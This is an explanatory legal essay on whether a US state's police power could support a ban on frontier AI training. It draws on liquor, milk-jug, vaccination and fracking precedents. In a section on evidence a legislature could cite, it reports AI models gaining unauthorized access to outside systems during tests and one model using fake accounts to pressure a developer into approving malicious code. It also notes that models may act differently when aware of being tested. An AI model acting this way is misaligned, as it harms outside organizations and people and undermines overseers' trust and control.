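# State police power as a basis for banning frontier AI training

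## What is a state's police power, and what would a ban on AI training forbid?

The police power is the general authority of an American state to make laws for the health, safety, welfare and morals of its people. Zoning rules, quarantines, professional licenses and most criminal law rest on it. States have also used it to ban entire lines of business. Kansas outlawed brewing in the 1880s, and in recent decades states have outlawed human reproductive cloning and hydraulic fracturing for oil and gas (fracking). Frazier and Langrée's *Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2026) describes state legislators who see advanced AI as a possible threat to human existence and assume that a state may act against it much as it would against an epidemic. Taken to its limit, that reasoning leads to a ban on frontier AI training, the computation that produces the most capable models.

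### Why a state needs no grant of power

Congress may legislate only where the Constitution gives it the power to do so. Under the Tenth Amendment, powers that the Constitution neither delegates to the United States nor denies to the states "are reserved to the States respectively, or to the people" (quoted in FindLaw's *Taxing and Police Powers Under the Tenth Amendment*). In *NFIB v. Sebelius*, the 2012 case on the federal health insurance law, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution is not the source of the states' power, so a state needs no authorization from it and may act unless some provision forbids the act (opinion reprinted by Miller Politics). His examples were punishing street crime, running public schools and zoning land.

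The Court returned to the point in *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which federal prosecutors had charged a woman under a statute that carries out a treaty. According to the Federal Bar Association (2015), she argued that Pennsylvania should punish her crimes and that the federal statute reached too far into the state's domain. The justices agreed that states have a broad authority, which the federal government lacks, to legislate for the public good.

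For AI training, state and federal power differ mainly in the burden of justifying a ban. Congress could very probably ban training too, because courts read its power over interstate commerce broadly, but it would have to base the ban on that power or another one granted by the Constitution. A state legislature doesn't have to cite a specific power, so anyone who challenges its ban has to identify a legal rule that blocks it. Frazier and Langrée rightly warn against the shorthand that states can do whatever the federal government cannot. The two governments' powers overlap across most of economic life, and much depends on how the law treats that overlap.

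State laws face four kinds of limits. State courts can strike down a statute that violates the state's constitution. The federal Constitution bars states from violating individual rights, such as free speech and due process. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, an effect called preemption. A state's authority also stops at its borders, so Ohio cannot punish a company for what it does in Indiana.

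*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (Harvard Law Review, 2026) explains that a president's preference for a different policy does not preempt state law. Ordinarily, Congress has to legislate or at least authorize the preemption. The essay responds to a December 2025 executive order directing the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set up an AI Litigation Task Force for that purpose the next month. The task force can sue, but it can win only under existing law.

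### Mugler v. Kansas and the power to prohibit

A state can abolish a trade as well as regulate it, and the leading authority for this is the U.S. Supreme Court's December 1887 decision in *Mugler v. Kansas*. Peter Mugler had built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877 for $10,000. In November 1880 the people of Kansas amended the state constitution to prohibit forever the manufacture and sale of intoxicating liquor, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. A statute that took effect in May 1881 made violations a crime. Mugler kept brewing without a permit. Kansas convicted him in two cases, one for a sale and one for manufacture, and fined him $100 in each. His building was worth no more than $2,500 for any purpose other than brewing.

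His lawyer, George Vest, conceded that a state could forbid people to make liquor for sale within its limits, or to make dynamite or nitroglycerine, which are dangerous by nature. But he argued that a state could not stop a man from brewing beer for his own use, for storage or for export, because the brewing itself endangered nobody. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the Court, replied that the legislature decides in the first instance whether a kind of manufacture will injure the public. Legislators could reasonably think that a right to brew at home would defeat prohibition. They could therefore treat making liquor as "a business in which no one may lawfully engage", without compensating the brewers for their loss.

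An AI company would probably repeat Vest's argument almost word for word. It would tell a court that running computers hurts nobody, and that any harm comes later, from how people use a model or how the model behaves after release. *Mugler* largely answers this argument. Kansas banned the making of a product because of the harm that followed once the product existed, without claiming that breweries themselves were dangerous, and Harlan accepted the ban as an ordinary use of the police power.

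He wrote that courts must still look at the substance of a law passed in the name of safety, and must strike it down if it has "no real or substantial relation" to health, morals or safety, or if it plainly invades a constitutional right. His facts were also easier than those of an AI case would be, because he could appeal to harms of drink that he took to be common knowledge and that statistics confirmed. The reach of the police power has also changed since then. Frazier and Langrée recount that courts in the early twentieth century read a broad liberty of contract into the Constitution and cut back the states' power over health, labor and markets, and that later courts restored it.

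### What frontier training is, and the example statute

A frontier AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The developer feeds the model huge quantities of text and other data, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks well. Engineers measure the work in arithmetic operations. A specialized chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to perform 10^25 of them, while 10,000 such chips would finish in less than twelve days. The chips have to exchange results continually, so developers usually put them in one large data center, or a few closely linked ones, with a large power supply. Training therefore happens at physical sites in particular states or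 countries, but the finished model is a file that its owner can copy and run anywhere.

A ban could take many forms. To keep the legal questions concrete, suppose that a state enacts the following invented law, the example statute:

> 1. No person shall train a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 operations on computers located in this state.
> 2. Whoever knowingly violates section 1 commits a felony. The penalty is up to five years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $100 million for an organization.
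> 3. The attorney general may ask a court to halt training that violates section 1.
> 4. This act does not restrict the use, sale or import of any model, or training below the threshold.

The example statute applies to any company, university or private person that carries out the training, regardless of where a company is headquartered. A data center owner who only rents out machines commits no offense unless the owner knowingly takes part. The statute does not cover federal agencies, because a state cannot criminalize the federal government's own operations. It has no permit process and no exception for research, so it is stricter than the Kansas liquor law, which allowed three exceptions. It is also much stricter than existing state AI laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require risk assessments and incident reports.

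Section 3 also has a precedent in Kansas. Besides fining brewers, the state could have a court declare an illegal brewery a common nuisance and shut it down. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that procedure too, partly because the law did not treat a place as a nuisance if it had stopped brewing when the ban took effect. The example statute likewise covers only training that takes place after its enactment.

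Under section 4, residents may still use the world's most powerful models, businesses may sell them, and a company may train one in a neighboring state and bring it back the same day. Only operations on machines inside the state count toward the threshold, so a developer could also split a training run between sites and keep the local share below the threshold. These gaps weaken the law's protection, but they also remove most of the constitutional problems that a broader law would raise.

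### Conduct at home and products from elsewhere

Much of that trouble comes from the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has inferred from this that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or unduly burden it, even where Congress has passed no law.

California's Proposition 12 shows what happens when a state regulates products made elsewhere. The law, which voters approved in November 2018, forbids the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork. Producers estimated that compliance would raise costs at the farm by 9.2 percent, with most of the increase falling outside the state, and they sued. The state won, but only after the case had gone through three courts, ending with the U.S. Supreme Court's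 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). An AI law on the same pattern would forbid anyone to sell or use, within the state, a model trained above the threshold anywhere in the world. Every developer with customers in the state would have to reconsider its training, wherever it took place. The example statute would place no requirements on a developer in Virginia or Texas.

*Mugler* left open whether Kansas could stop people from brewing for export. The Court took up a similar question soon afterward in *Kidd v. Pearson* (1888). J. S. Kidd ran a distillery in Polk County, Iowa, and sold everything it made outside the state. Iowa allowed distilling only for mechanical, medicinal, culinary and sacramental purposes. Its courts read those exceptions as covering only sales inside Iowa, so they ordered the distillery shut. The justices affirmed. Iowa had banned manufacture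 within its borders, and had not tried to control people or property in other states or liquor on its way out. The law did not regulate interstate commerce merely because it would reduce exports. The justices were willing to concede that a state could not block the export of lawfully made goods, but Kidd's liquor had not been lawfully made.

*Kidd* would help a lawyer defend the example statute, but it would not be enough on its own. The decision left manufacture to the states and commerce to Congress, and EBSCO's *Kidd v. Pearson* notes that this line is no longer valid. Congress now routinely regulates manufacturing. *Ross* itself is the better modern support. The majority refused to adopt a near-automatic rule against state laws that in practice control commerce elsewhere, and noted that environmental laws often determine where companies make their goods. Discrimination is the core of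 the doctrine, and the older decisions that the pork producers relied on had struck down laws that sheltered local sellers from outside competition. A state that bans training within its own borders instead drives business away and treats local and outside companies alike.

A challenge is still possible. Frazier and Langrée contend that laws on the training of AI models would "invariably regulate interstate commerce in AI technologies". That is true of nearly any law about a national industry, and after *Ross* it does little to decide whether such a law is valid. A challenger would do better with the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a case about an Arizona order that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court may strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

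The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how much of this test survives. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought that no court could weigh the producers' costs against the moral and health interests of Californians. The other six accepted that courts can, though two of them, Sotomayor and Kagan, found that the producers had not alleged a substantial burden. The weighing would be odd for the example statute, because the burden on commerce and the benefit to residents would grow together. Both would be small if developers could easily move their training to another state, and larger if they could not because the state holds a large share of the country's suitable data centers.

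The Harvard Law Review essay argues that state AI laws raise few problems under this doctrine, largely because online companies can now adapt their services to each state's rules. That reasoning applies better to chatbots than to training, because developers don't train a separate model for each state. But a ban on training within a state depends less on that reasoning, because a company can comply by training elsewhere.

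### Fracking, cloning and nuclear plants

No court has ruled on such a statute, so the best guide is how similar bans have fared. Like AI training, fracking is an industrial activity at a fixed site, and residents of a state that bans it can still buy the same product from elsewhere. But the harms that states cite, such as polluted water, occur mainly near the well, while the harm feared from AI could occur anywhere. Bans on human reproductive cloning, like a training ban, forbid people to create something because of what its existence might lead to, but they affected no large industry and rest partly on moral objections to the act itself. New nuclear plants, like frontier training, raise fears of a rare and very large disaster, but Congress reserved the regulation of radiation safety to the federal government decades ago, which it has not done for the safety of AI training.

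## How much proof of danger does a state need?

A state would need very little proof to defend a ban on frontier AI training under the federal Constitution, even though the disaster it would aim to prevent has never happened and experts disagree about how likely it is. Justice Harlan had an easier case with the Kansas liquor ban, which he could uphold without weighing much evidence because he took the harms of drink to be common knowledge. Unless a law burdens a specially protected right, such as free speech, or sorts people by race or a similar trait, federal judges apply a lenient test called rational-basis review. They uphold the law if it is rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Courts in a few states use stricter tests under their own constitutions, where the evidence could decide the case.

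### Who has to prove what

A developer with a data center in the state could sue to block the example statute under two clauses of the Fourteenth Amendment. It could argue that the statute violates the Due Process Clause by arbitrarily taking away its freedom to do business. It could also argue that the statute violates the Equal Protection Clause, which requires a state to have a reason for treating similar people differently, by making a training run just above 10^25 operations a felony while a run just below is legal. Judges review both claims in much the same way.

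A judge would first ask whether the law has a legitimate aim, meaning one the Constitution allows a state to pursue. Nearly any public purpose qualifies, including saving energy and reducing garbage. Protecting residents from death or injury clearly does, though whether a state may pursue benefits that fall mostly outside its borders is a separate question. The judge would then ask whether legislators could reasonably have believed, even if mistakenly, that the ban would serve its aim. The developer has to show that no reasonable legislator could have believed this, and the state doesn't have to prove anything.

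The Supreme Court applied this rule most leniently in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993). Congress required cable television systems to obtain franchises from local governments, but exempted systems that served only commonly owned or managed buildings and did not use public rights-of-way. A company that ran wires from one rooftop satellite dish to several buildings therefore needed a franchise if the buildings had different owners but not if they had the same owner. An appeals court saw no rational ground for the distinction.

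Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the Court, suggested two reasons Congress might have had. It might have assumed that commonly owned systems were small, or that a single landlord could bargain for all the tenants, so the benefits of regulating these systems would not justify the costs. Or it might have feared that the first company to put a dish on a block of separately owned buildings would gain a local monopoly, because it could reach the next building with just a cable while any competitor would need its own dish. Nobody had to show that Congress had actually considered either reason. Thomas wrote that challengers must negate every conceivable basis for a law, and that legislators may act on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". All nine justices voted to reverse the appeals court.

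Thomas justified this restraint as preserving the legislature's independence. A legislature has no duty to explain its laws, so a court has no official explanation to test. In a lawsuit over AI training, the state's lawyers could defend the ban with arguments that no legislator had made. It would not matter if the sponsor had believed something absurd about AI, as long as a sensible reason was available.

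The Institute for Justice's *The Rational Basis Test*, a critical history by a law firm that represents small businesses against regulators, discusses *Beach* alongside a case on involuntary commitment that the Supreme Court decided later the same month. The state had to meet the standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt to commit a person with a mental illness, but a lower standard to commit a person with an intellectual disability. The Court upheld that distinction under the same rational basis test, although physical liberty was at stake. A company's freedom to run a particular computation is a modest interest by comparison.

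### Eyeglasses and milk jugs

A law can survive even if a trial judge has heard the evidence and found that the law does no good. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical Co.* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law on opticians, who grind lenses and fit frames. The law barred them from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames or replacing a broken lens without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist. The trial court had found that an optician could measure a fragment of the broken lens with ordinary instruments, and concluded that the rule had no reasonable connection to health. Justice William Douglas conceded that the rule might be "needless, wasteful" in many cases. But he reasoned that legislators might have concluded that a prescription was necessary often enough to require one every time, or that each repair was a good occasion to check for eye disease. He also accepted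 an exemption for sellers of ready-to-wear glasses.

The Supreme Court's *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981) is closer to what an AI company would face, because the challengers had a great deal of evidence. In 1977 Minnesota banned the sale of milk in throwaway plastic jugs, apparently the first state to do so, but still allowed paperboard cartons. The state said it wanted to conserve resources, save energy and reduce solid waste. Dairies and plastics companies sued. After long hearings, the trial judge called the evidence "in sharp conflict" and resolved it in the companies' favor. He found that the ban would not achieve its aims because shoppers would switch to cartons, which did more harm. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the ban was irrational.

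Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, reversed. He accepted that the Minnesota court might be right that the ban was a poor way to save energy. But the legislature had a reputable study before it, the question was "at least debatable", and a state does not have to convince a court that its judgment is correct. A company cannot defeat a law merely by presenting better evidence at trial than the legislature had.

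One of Minnesota's arguments would suit an AI ban well. The state said it wanted to act before the plastic jug became entrenched. Dairies had already ordered the molding machines, only one firm was well established in the new business, and legislators argued that the jug would be very hard to stop once the investment had been made. Brennan accepted this as a rational way to buy time for better containers. A state that has no frontier training yet could make the same argument about data centers, because a ban is least disruptive before companies and towns depend on them.

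Brennan left open whether Minnesota could have won without the court hearing any evidence. Thomas later wrote in *Beach* that a legislature's choice "is not subject to courtroom factfinding", which suggests that a judge could often dismiss an AI company's challenge at the start, before its experts could testify.

### When experts disagree

The Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) is the oldest authority on dangers whose existence is in doubt, which the milk jug and eyeglasses cases did not involve. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, the city's board of health ordered everyone not successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated. A resident named Jacobson refused. At trial he offered evidence that vaccination was useless or harmful, but the judge excluded all of it, and the court fined him five dollars.

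Harlan, who had also written *Mugler*, affirmed the conviction. He reasoned that the legislature presumably knew some doctors rejected vaccination, and that it had to choose between the two theories and was not obliged to leave the choice to a judge or jury. He quoted at length from a New York decision in which the judges said that a legislature may act on a common belief even if science might one day show it to be wrong.

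AI companies would have good grounds to distinguish *Jacobson*. Smallpox was already in Cambridge, most doctors favored vaccination, and the practice was a century old. Harlan also warned that judges could step in if officials went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. A training ban would have the support of a respectable body of experts, but it would have no track record and would not be responding to an existing outbreak. *Jacobson* establishes that a legislature may pick a side in a scientific dispute, but it is weaker authority for acting before any harm has appeared.

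The modern statement of this point is *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), in which Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the Supreme Court that it has given legislatures "wide discretion" where there is medical and scientific uncertainty. Congress had banned one method of late abortion, with no exception for the woman's health. Some doctors testified that this method was sometimes the safest, others said its advantages were speculative, and the three federal trial courts that heard the evidence did not fully agree about it. The Court upheld the ban. In 2022 it overruled the abortion precedents Kennedy was applying, but he relied on other decisions for this point, including *Jacobson*, so it probably still holds.

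Kennedy refused, however, to uphold the ban based on Congress's findings alone. He wrote that judges have an independent duty to check the facts when constitutional rights are at stake, and that some of these findings were false. Congress had declared that no medical school taught the procedure, although some did, and that a medical consensus considered it never necessary, although doctors disagreed. A training ban could face the same problem if a court applied heightened scrutiny, for instance on free speech grounds. A legislative finding that scientists agree frontier AI will cause a catastrophe would then be easy to rebut. It would be accurate, and sufficient for rational-basis review, to find instead that qualified experts disagree and that some of them consider a catastrophe likely.

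### What a legislature could cite

A state's most convenient evidence is the companies' own statements. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence declaration that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Anthropic now regularly publishes assessments of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Among the limitations of its analysis, the company listed the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that dangerous abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". The second limitation is useful to a state whose law depends on the scale of training. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report, notes that the company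 had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", and that its best task-based tests for automated research had saturated and no longer measured much.

A legislature could also cite real incidents. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests that the same contractor had built. The testers told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three cases after scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in August among transcripts the first scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

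A separate case, from a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, looks worse. Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

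These incidents show that a model can act against real people even when its operators do not intend it. They are much weaker evidence for a ban on training, because the harm was small and arose in testing, and rules on how companies isolate their tests would address it more directly. A state's lawyers would do best to present the incidents as a sign that developers control their models poorly, and to rely on other sources for evidence of catastrophic risk.

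The International AI Safety Report is a review of research written by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the backing of some 30 countries. Its first edition, published in January 2025, recorded broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not escape human control, but wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts considered a loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but serious enough to deserve attention. This record suits a state well, because under *Clover Leaf* the state needs to show only that the danger is debatable.

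The most awkward source for a state seeking a ban is METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the company was right. They worked only from its internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. The following month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged the July models to be low risk on a different danger, that AI speeds up AI research faster than anyone can manage.

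Any company that challenged a ban would quote these sentences. The state could point out that Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report fell far short of what was needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Further training, which the ban would stop, makes models more capable and so weakens the main reason for reassurance. In November, METR also found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

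The public cannot check most of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's staff found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen. Legislators who cannot see the evidence have a decent argument for caution, though it is a better argument for a disclosure law than for a ban.

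### Speculation, poor fit and relocation

After *Beach*, a challenger cannot win by showing that a danger is unproven. It would have to show that nobody could rationally believe in the danger, which is hard when the industry's own leaders have described it in public. Douglas wrote in *Lee Optical* that it is enough "that there is an evil at hand for correction", and a lawyer could argue that an AI catastrophe is not at hand. But the monopoly that Thomas imagined in *Beach* was not at hand either, and most of the plastic jugs that Minnesota banned did not exist yet. The main difference from the earlier cases is the size of the burden. A training ban could idle buildings that cost billions of dollars, while dairies lost little by changing their packaging. Judges are not supposed to weigh that burden against the evidence under rational-basis review, though some would surely be tempted to.

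Another complaint is that the example statute is both too broad and too narrow for its aim. It forbids training runs that would produce harmless models, and its threshold of 10^25 operations would probably also cover models like those whose risk METR has just called low. Yet using and selling the models it covers would remain legal.

If challengers say a training threshold is too broad, a state can answer that nobody yet knows how to tell in advance which large run will produce a dangerous model, and that a number is easier to enforce than a prediction. The choice of number is nearly immune from challenge, since Thomas wrote in *Beach* that the exact place where a legislature draws a necessary line is "virtually unreviewable". If they say the ban is too narrow, the state can cite *Clover Leaf*, which upheld Minnesota's ban on plastic milk jugs even though the state still allowed paperboard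 cartons, which also harmed the environment. Brennan wrote that a legislature may attack a problem in stages. A state could say that it began with training because data centers are easier to find than files, and because a ban on models from elsewhere would invite a lawsuit under the dormant Commerce Clause.

Relocation is the most serious objection to the policy. If developers train the same models in the next state, residents face the same danger and lose the jobs. The Minnesota trial judge had found almost the same problem with the milk container ban, concluding that it would only push buyers toward a worse container. Brennan replied that whether the law would work in fact "is not the question", because legislators need only be able to think that it might.

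Legislators could rationally think that a state ban would delay frontier training, because moving a large run takes time and money, suitable sites with enough electricity are limited, and other states might copy the law. How much training a single state could stop is uncertain, and it would be far more in a state with many large data centers than in a state with none. Even a small delay would be enough for rational-basis review. In a state with no frontier training, the law might never reach a court, because a company has to show some injury before it can sue.

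### Hostility and favoritism

States sometimes fail the lenient test. Farrell's *Successful Rational Basis Claims* (1999) surveys the claims that won in the Supreme Court between its 1971 term and *Romer v. Evans* in 1996, and the best-known involve contempt for a particular group. In *Department of Agriculture v. Moreno* (1973), the justices struck down a federal rule that denied food stamps to households of unrelated people. The legislative record suggested that Congress wanted to exclude hippie communes, and the Court held that a bare desire to harm an unpopular group is not a legitimate interest. The government also argued that the rule would prevent fraud, but the justices did not believe it.

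In *City of Cleburne v. Cleburne Living Center* (1985), a Texas city required a special permit for a group home for people with intellectual disabilities, but not for fraternity houses, hospitals or nursing homes. The city cited flood risk, crowding and neighbors' worries. The justices found that these reasons applied equally to the buildings that needed no permit, and concluded that the city had acted on irrational prejudice. Their review was much more skeptical than in *Beach*, where judges were expected to think of reasons for the legislature.

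An AI company would be unlikely to get the same treatment, even if the ban's sponsors had spent the floor debate denouncing tech billionaires. Large developers are not a vulnerable minority, and they can lobby legislators. More importantly, in both cases the justices considered the other explanations and were left only with hostility, while a training ban would have an obvious safety rationale that hostile speeches could not erase.

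Favoritism toward local business is a more realistic legal risk. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), Benedictine monks who made plain wooden caskets challenged a Louisiana law that allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets to the public. The state said the law protected consumers and public health, but Louisiana set no standards for building caskets and did not require a casket for burial. The federal appeals court that covers Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas considered these facts, rejected the state's explanations, and held that protecting an industry from competition is not in itself a legitimate state interest. Other federal appeals courts have disagreed on that last point, and the Supreme Court has not settled it.

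The example statute exempts nobody, but a legislature could change that by amendment. Exempting companies with headquarters in the state, or one favored local firm, would make the safety rationale look false and invite a claim of discrimination under the dormant Commerce Clause. Justice Lewis Powell pointed out in his separate opinion in *Clover Leaf* that judges in Commerce Clause cases may disregard a stated purpose that they consider a pretext, which they rarely do on rational-basis review. Exempting operators who were already in business would be legally safer. Brennan cited an earlier decision that let New Orleans ban pushcart food vendors but spare two who had worked there for more than eight years.

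### Stricter tests in Texas, Pennsylvania and Georgia

In a footnote to *Clover Leaf*, Brennan confirmed that a state court may apply a more stringent standard under its own constitution than the federal Constitution requires, and several state courts have done so when reviewing economic laws. A developer would have to bring a state constitutional claim in state court, since federal courts may not order state officials to obey state law.

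Texas is the most important example because so many large data centers are there. In *Patel v. Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation* (2015), eyebrow threaders challenged a rule requiring them to complete 750 hours of beauty training, much of it unrelated to threading. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for them under the state constitution's guarantee of "due course of the law". Texas courts still presume that a law is valid, but a challenger can win by showing that the law's actual effect on them has no rational connection to the state's interest, or is so burdensome that it is oppressive in light of that interest. Judges consider evidence when deciding this.

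In *Ladd v. Real Estate Commission* (2020), Pennsylvania's highest court revived a lawsuit by a woman who managed vacation rentals for a few clients and would have needed a full real estate broker's license to continue. Under the court's test, a law must not be unreasonable, unduly oppressive or patently beyond the necessities of the case, and it must have a real and substantial relation to its aim. The wording is close to Harlan's in *Mugler*, but Pennsylvania judges apply it more strictly than federal judges now do. In *Raffensperger v. Jackson* (2023), Georgia's highest court struck down a licensing law for lactation consultants, who help new mothers breastfeed. The court required the restriction to be reasonably necessary to a specific interest in health, safety or welfare, and the state could not show that unlicensed consultants had harmed anyone.

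All three disputes were about licenses for ordinary, low-risk work, and the state's safety argument in each was close to an afterthought. A training ban would rest on a much larger danger, and the state could cite years of public warnings and METR's doubts about safeguards. Texas judges in particular would weigh the law's burden against the state's interest, and if they accept that the danger is real, it is difficult to call a law oppressive when it aims to prevent mass death. But they might not accept that. They would hear evidence that is irrelevant under the federal test, including the finding that current risk was low.

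Relocation would also become a legal problem in Texas, because the test there is the law's actual effect. If a developer could show that it had moved its training to Oklahoma within weeks and sold the same model in Dallas, the ban would look like a heavy burden with no benefit. The ban's lack of exceptions would hurt the state in Pennsylvania and Georgia, where a judge could ask why it was necessary to forbid a training run that everyone agreed was safe. A permit for developers who can demonstrate safety would largely answer that objection. The state would have one advantage in such a trial, because a company that claimed its training was safe would probably have to hand over internal evidence of the kind that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

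Georgia's rule protects the right to pursue a lawful occupation, and a legislature that bans an occupation might argue that it is no longer lawful. A court would probably resist this argument, because accepting it would let a state escape review by banning a trade instead of regulating it. But it is unclear how a court would treat a business that is only a few years old and that the state has banned for safety reasons.

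A state can also avoid its own constitution's limits by amending it, as Kansas did for its liquor ban. If voters amended their state's constitution to ban AI training, developers could no longer rely on its general guarantee of economic liberty and would have only their federal claims.

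## What do the state bans on fracking show?

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, extracts oil and gas from dense rock such as shale by pumping fluid, usually water mixed with sand and chemicals, underground at high pressure to crack the rock. Vermont, New York, Maryland and Washington have banned it statewide. New York's ban is the closest precedent for a ban on AI training, because state officials refused to allow fracking on the stated ground that they did not know how dangerous it was. Landowners have sued the state several times, but no court has decided whether that uncertainty is a good enough reason.

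### How Vermont, Maryland and Washington banned it

Vermont became the first state to ban fracking when Governor Peter Shumlin signed its ban on May 16, 2012. The Vermont General Assembly's *Hydraulic fracturing; prohibition* (2012) is two sentences long. One forbids anyone to frack in the state, and the other forbids anyone there to collect, store or treat the wastewater.

Vermont's legislators presented the ban as provisional. They wrote in the bill that the state should repeal it once companies could frack without any risk of contaminating groundwater (Greenwald, *Vermont bans hydraulic fracturing*, 2012). *Act No. 152 (H.464)* (Vermont General Assembly, 2012) also required two reports, one due in 2015 recommending how to regulate fracking and one due in 2016 on its safety and whether to lift the ban. The ban is still law, and the legislature amended that section of the statute as recently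 as 2023.

Maryland first delayed fracking through a law that told the state's environment department to write rules for it but barred the department from issuing permits until October 2017 (Crouse and McLusky, *Maryland General Assembly Bans Fracking*, 2017). Before that date, the legislature replaced the delay with a permanent ban. The Senate passed the ban 36 to 10, and the governor approved it on April 4, 2017 (Maryland General Assembly, *Oil and Natural Gas*, 2017). A separate bill would have made fracking a misdemeanor punishable by up to five years in prison, the same maximum as in the example statute (LegiScan, *Criminal Law*, 2017). A House committee rejected that bill three days after the governor approved the ban, perhaps because it looked redundant by then.

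Washington's ban, which Governor Jay Inslee signed in May 2019, covers only fracking for oil and natural gas. The sponsor's reasons, listed in Washington Senate Democrats' *Governor signs prohibition on fracking in Washington* (2019), included heavy water use, contaminated drinking water and spills. The first draft of Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5145* (2019) opened with findings, including that fracking was a relatively new technology and that very little was known about what its waste fluids might do to groundwater. The legislature removed the findings before it passed the bill. That probably made no legal difference, since *Beach* does not require a legislature to give reasons.

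### New York's long review

New York stopped fracking through its governor and an agency, and the legislature followed years later. The state's Department of Environmental Conservation already controlled drilling through permits. Its 1992 study of gas drilling did not cover some significant impacts of high-volume fracking, according to the executive summary of its *Final Supplemental Generic Environmental Impact Statement* (2015). In 2008 Governor David Paterson directed the department to study those impacts. State environmental law barred it from issuing permits for high-volume fracking until the study was complete, so the study acted as a moratorium that required no legislative vote.

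The department was at first working out how to allow fracking. It published a draft of its review in 2009. Paterson confirmed the freeze on permits by executive order in 2010, and his successor, Andrew Cuomo, kept it in place. In September 2011 the department published a revised draft and proposed regulations for fracking, which it revised in December 2012.

In 2012 the environmental commissioner asked the state's Health Department to assess fracking's possible harm to human health. Its staff read the scientific literature, hired outside experts, made field visits and talked to interested groups, according to the history in *Morabito et al v. State of New York et al* (US District Court for the Western District of New York). On December 17, 2014, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, recommended that fracking not go forward. Cuomo announced the ban the same day in a televised cabinet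 meeting, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Issues Statewide Fracking Ban* (2014).

The Health Department's reasoning matters more for AI than its verdict. A blog post, *Fracking NY State Report Reveals* (2014), reprints the key passage. The reviewers conceded that full certainty would probably never be reached. They found significant uncertainty about which illnesses fracking might cause, how likely they were, and how well some of the protective measures worked. They did not estimate how many people would fall ill. They recommended that New York hold off "until the science provides sufficient information to determine the level of risk" and whether it could be managed. In effect, they treated the lack of evidence as a reason to refuse drilling until research supported it.

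The environmental department adopted the same reasoning. Its legally binding findings statement, which ended the review on June 29, 2015, cited unavoidable environmental damage and scientific uncertainty. After considering more than 260,000 public comments (Babst Calland's *New York Formally Bans High-Volume Hydraulic Fracturing to Develop Marcellus Shale*), the department concluded that no feasible alternative would deal adequately with the damage and the uncertainty. It chose the "No Action alternative", which here meant that it would issue no permits and that the state would prohibit fracking (quoted in Earthjustice's *It's Official*).

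Lawyers who followed the industry harshly criticized New York's decision. Barclay Damon's *NY's Ban on Hydraulic Fracturing* (2014) called it politics "under the veil of 'science'" and said that six years, five months and 25 days of review had ended in unanswered questions. National Law Review's *New York State Formally Adopts Ban on Fracking* complained of vague claims about a health risk that nobody had quantified. That complaint is accurate, and though it would matter little in a challenge to a statute, it matters more against an agency's decision, because a New York court can review whether the decision was arbitrary and examine the record behind it.

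In 2020 the legislature turned the agency's decision into a statute, which bars the state from issuing permits for wells that use 300,000 gallons of water or more for fracking. This limit rules out practically every shale well. *Woodward v. Lefton* (McDonald, Jennings and Fry 2026), a complaint against the ban, cites the state's estimate that a complete well needs between 2.4 and 7.8 million gallons.

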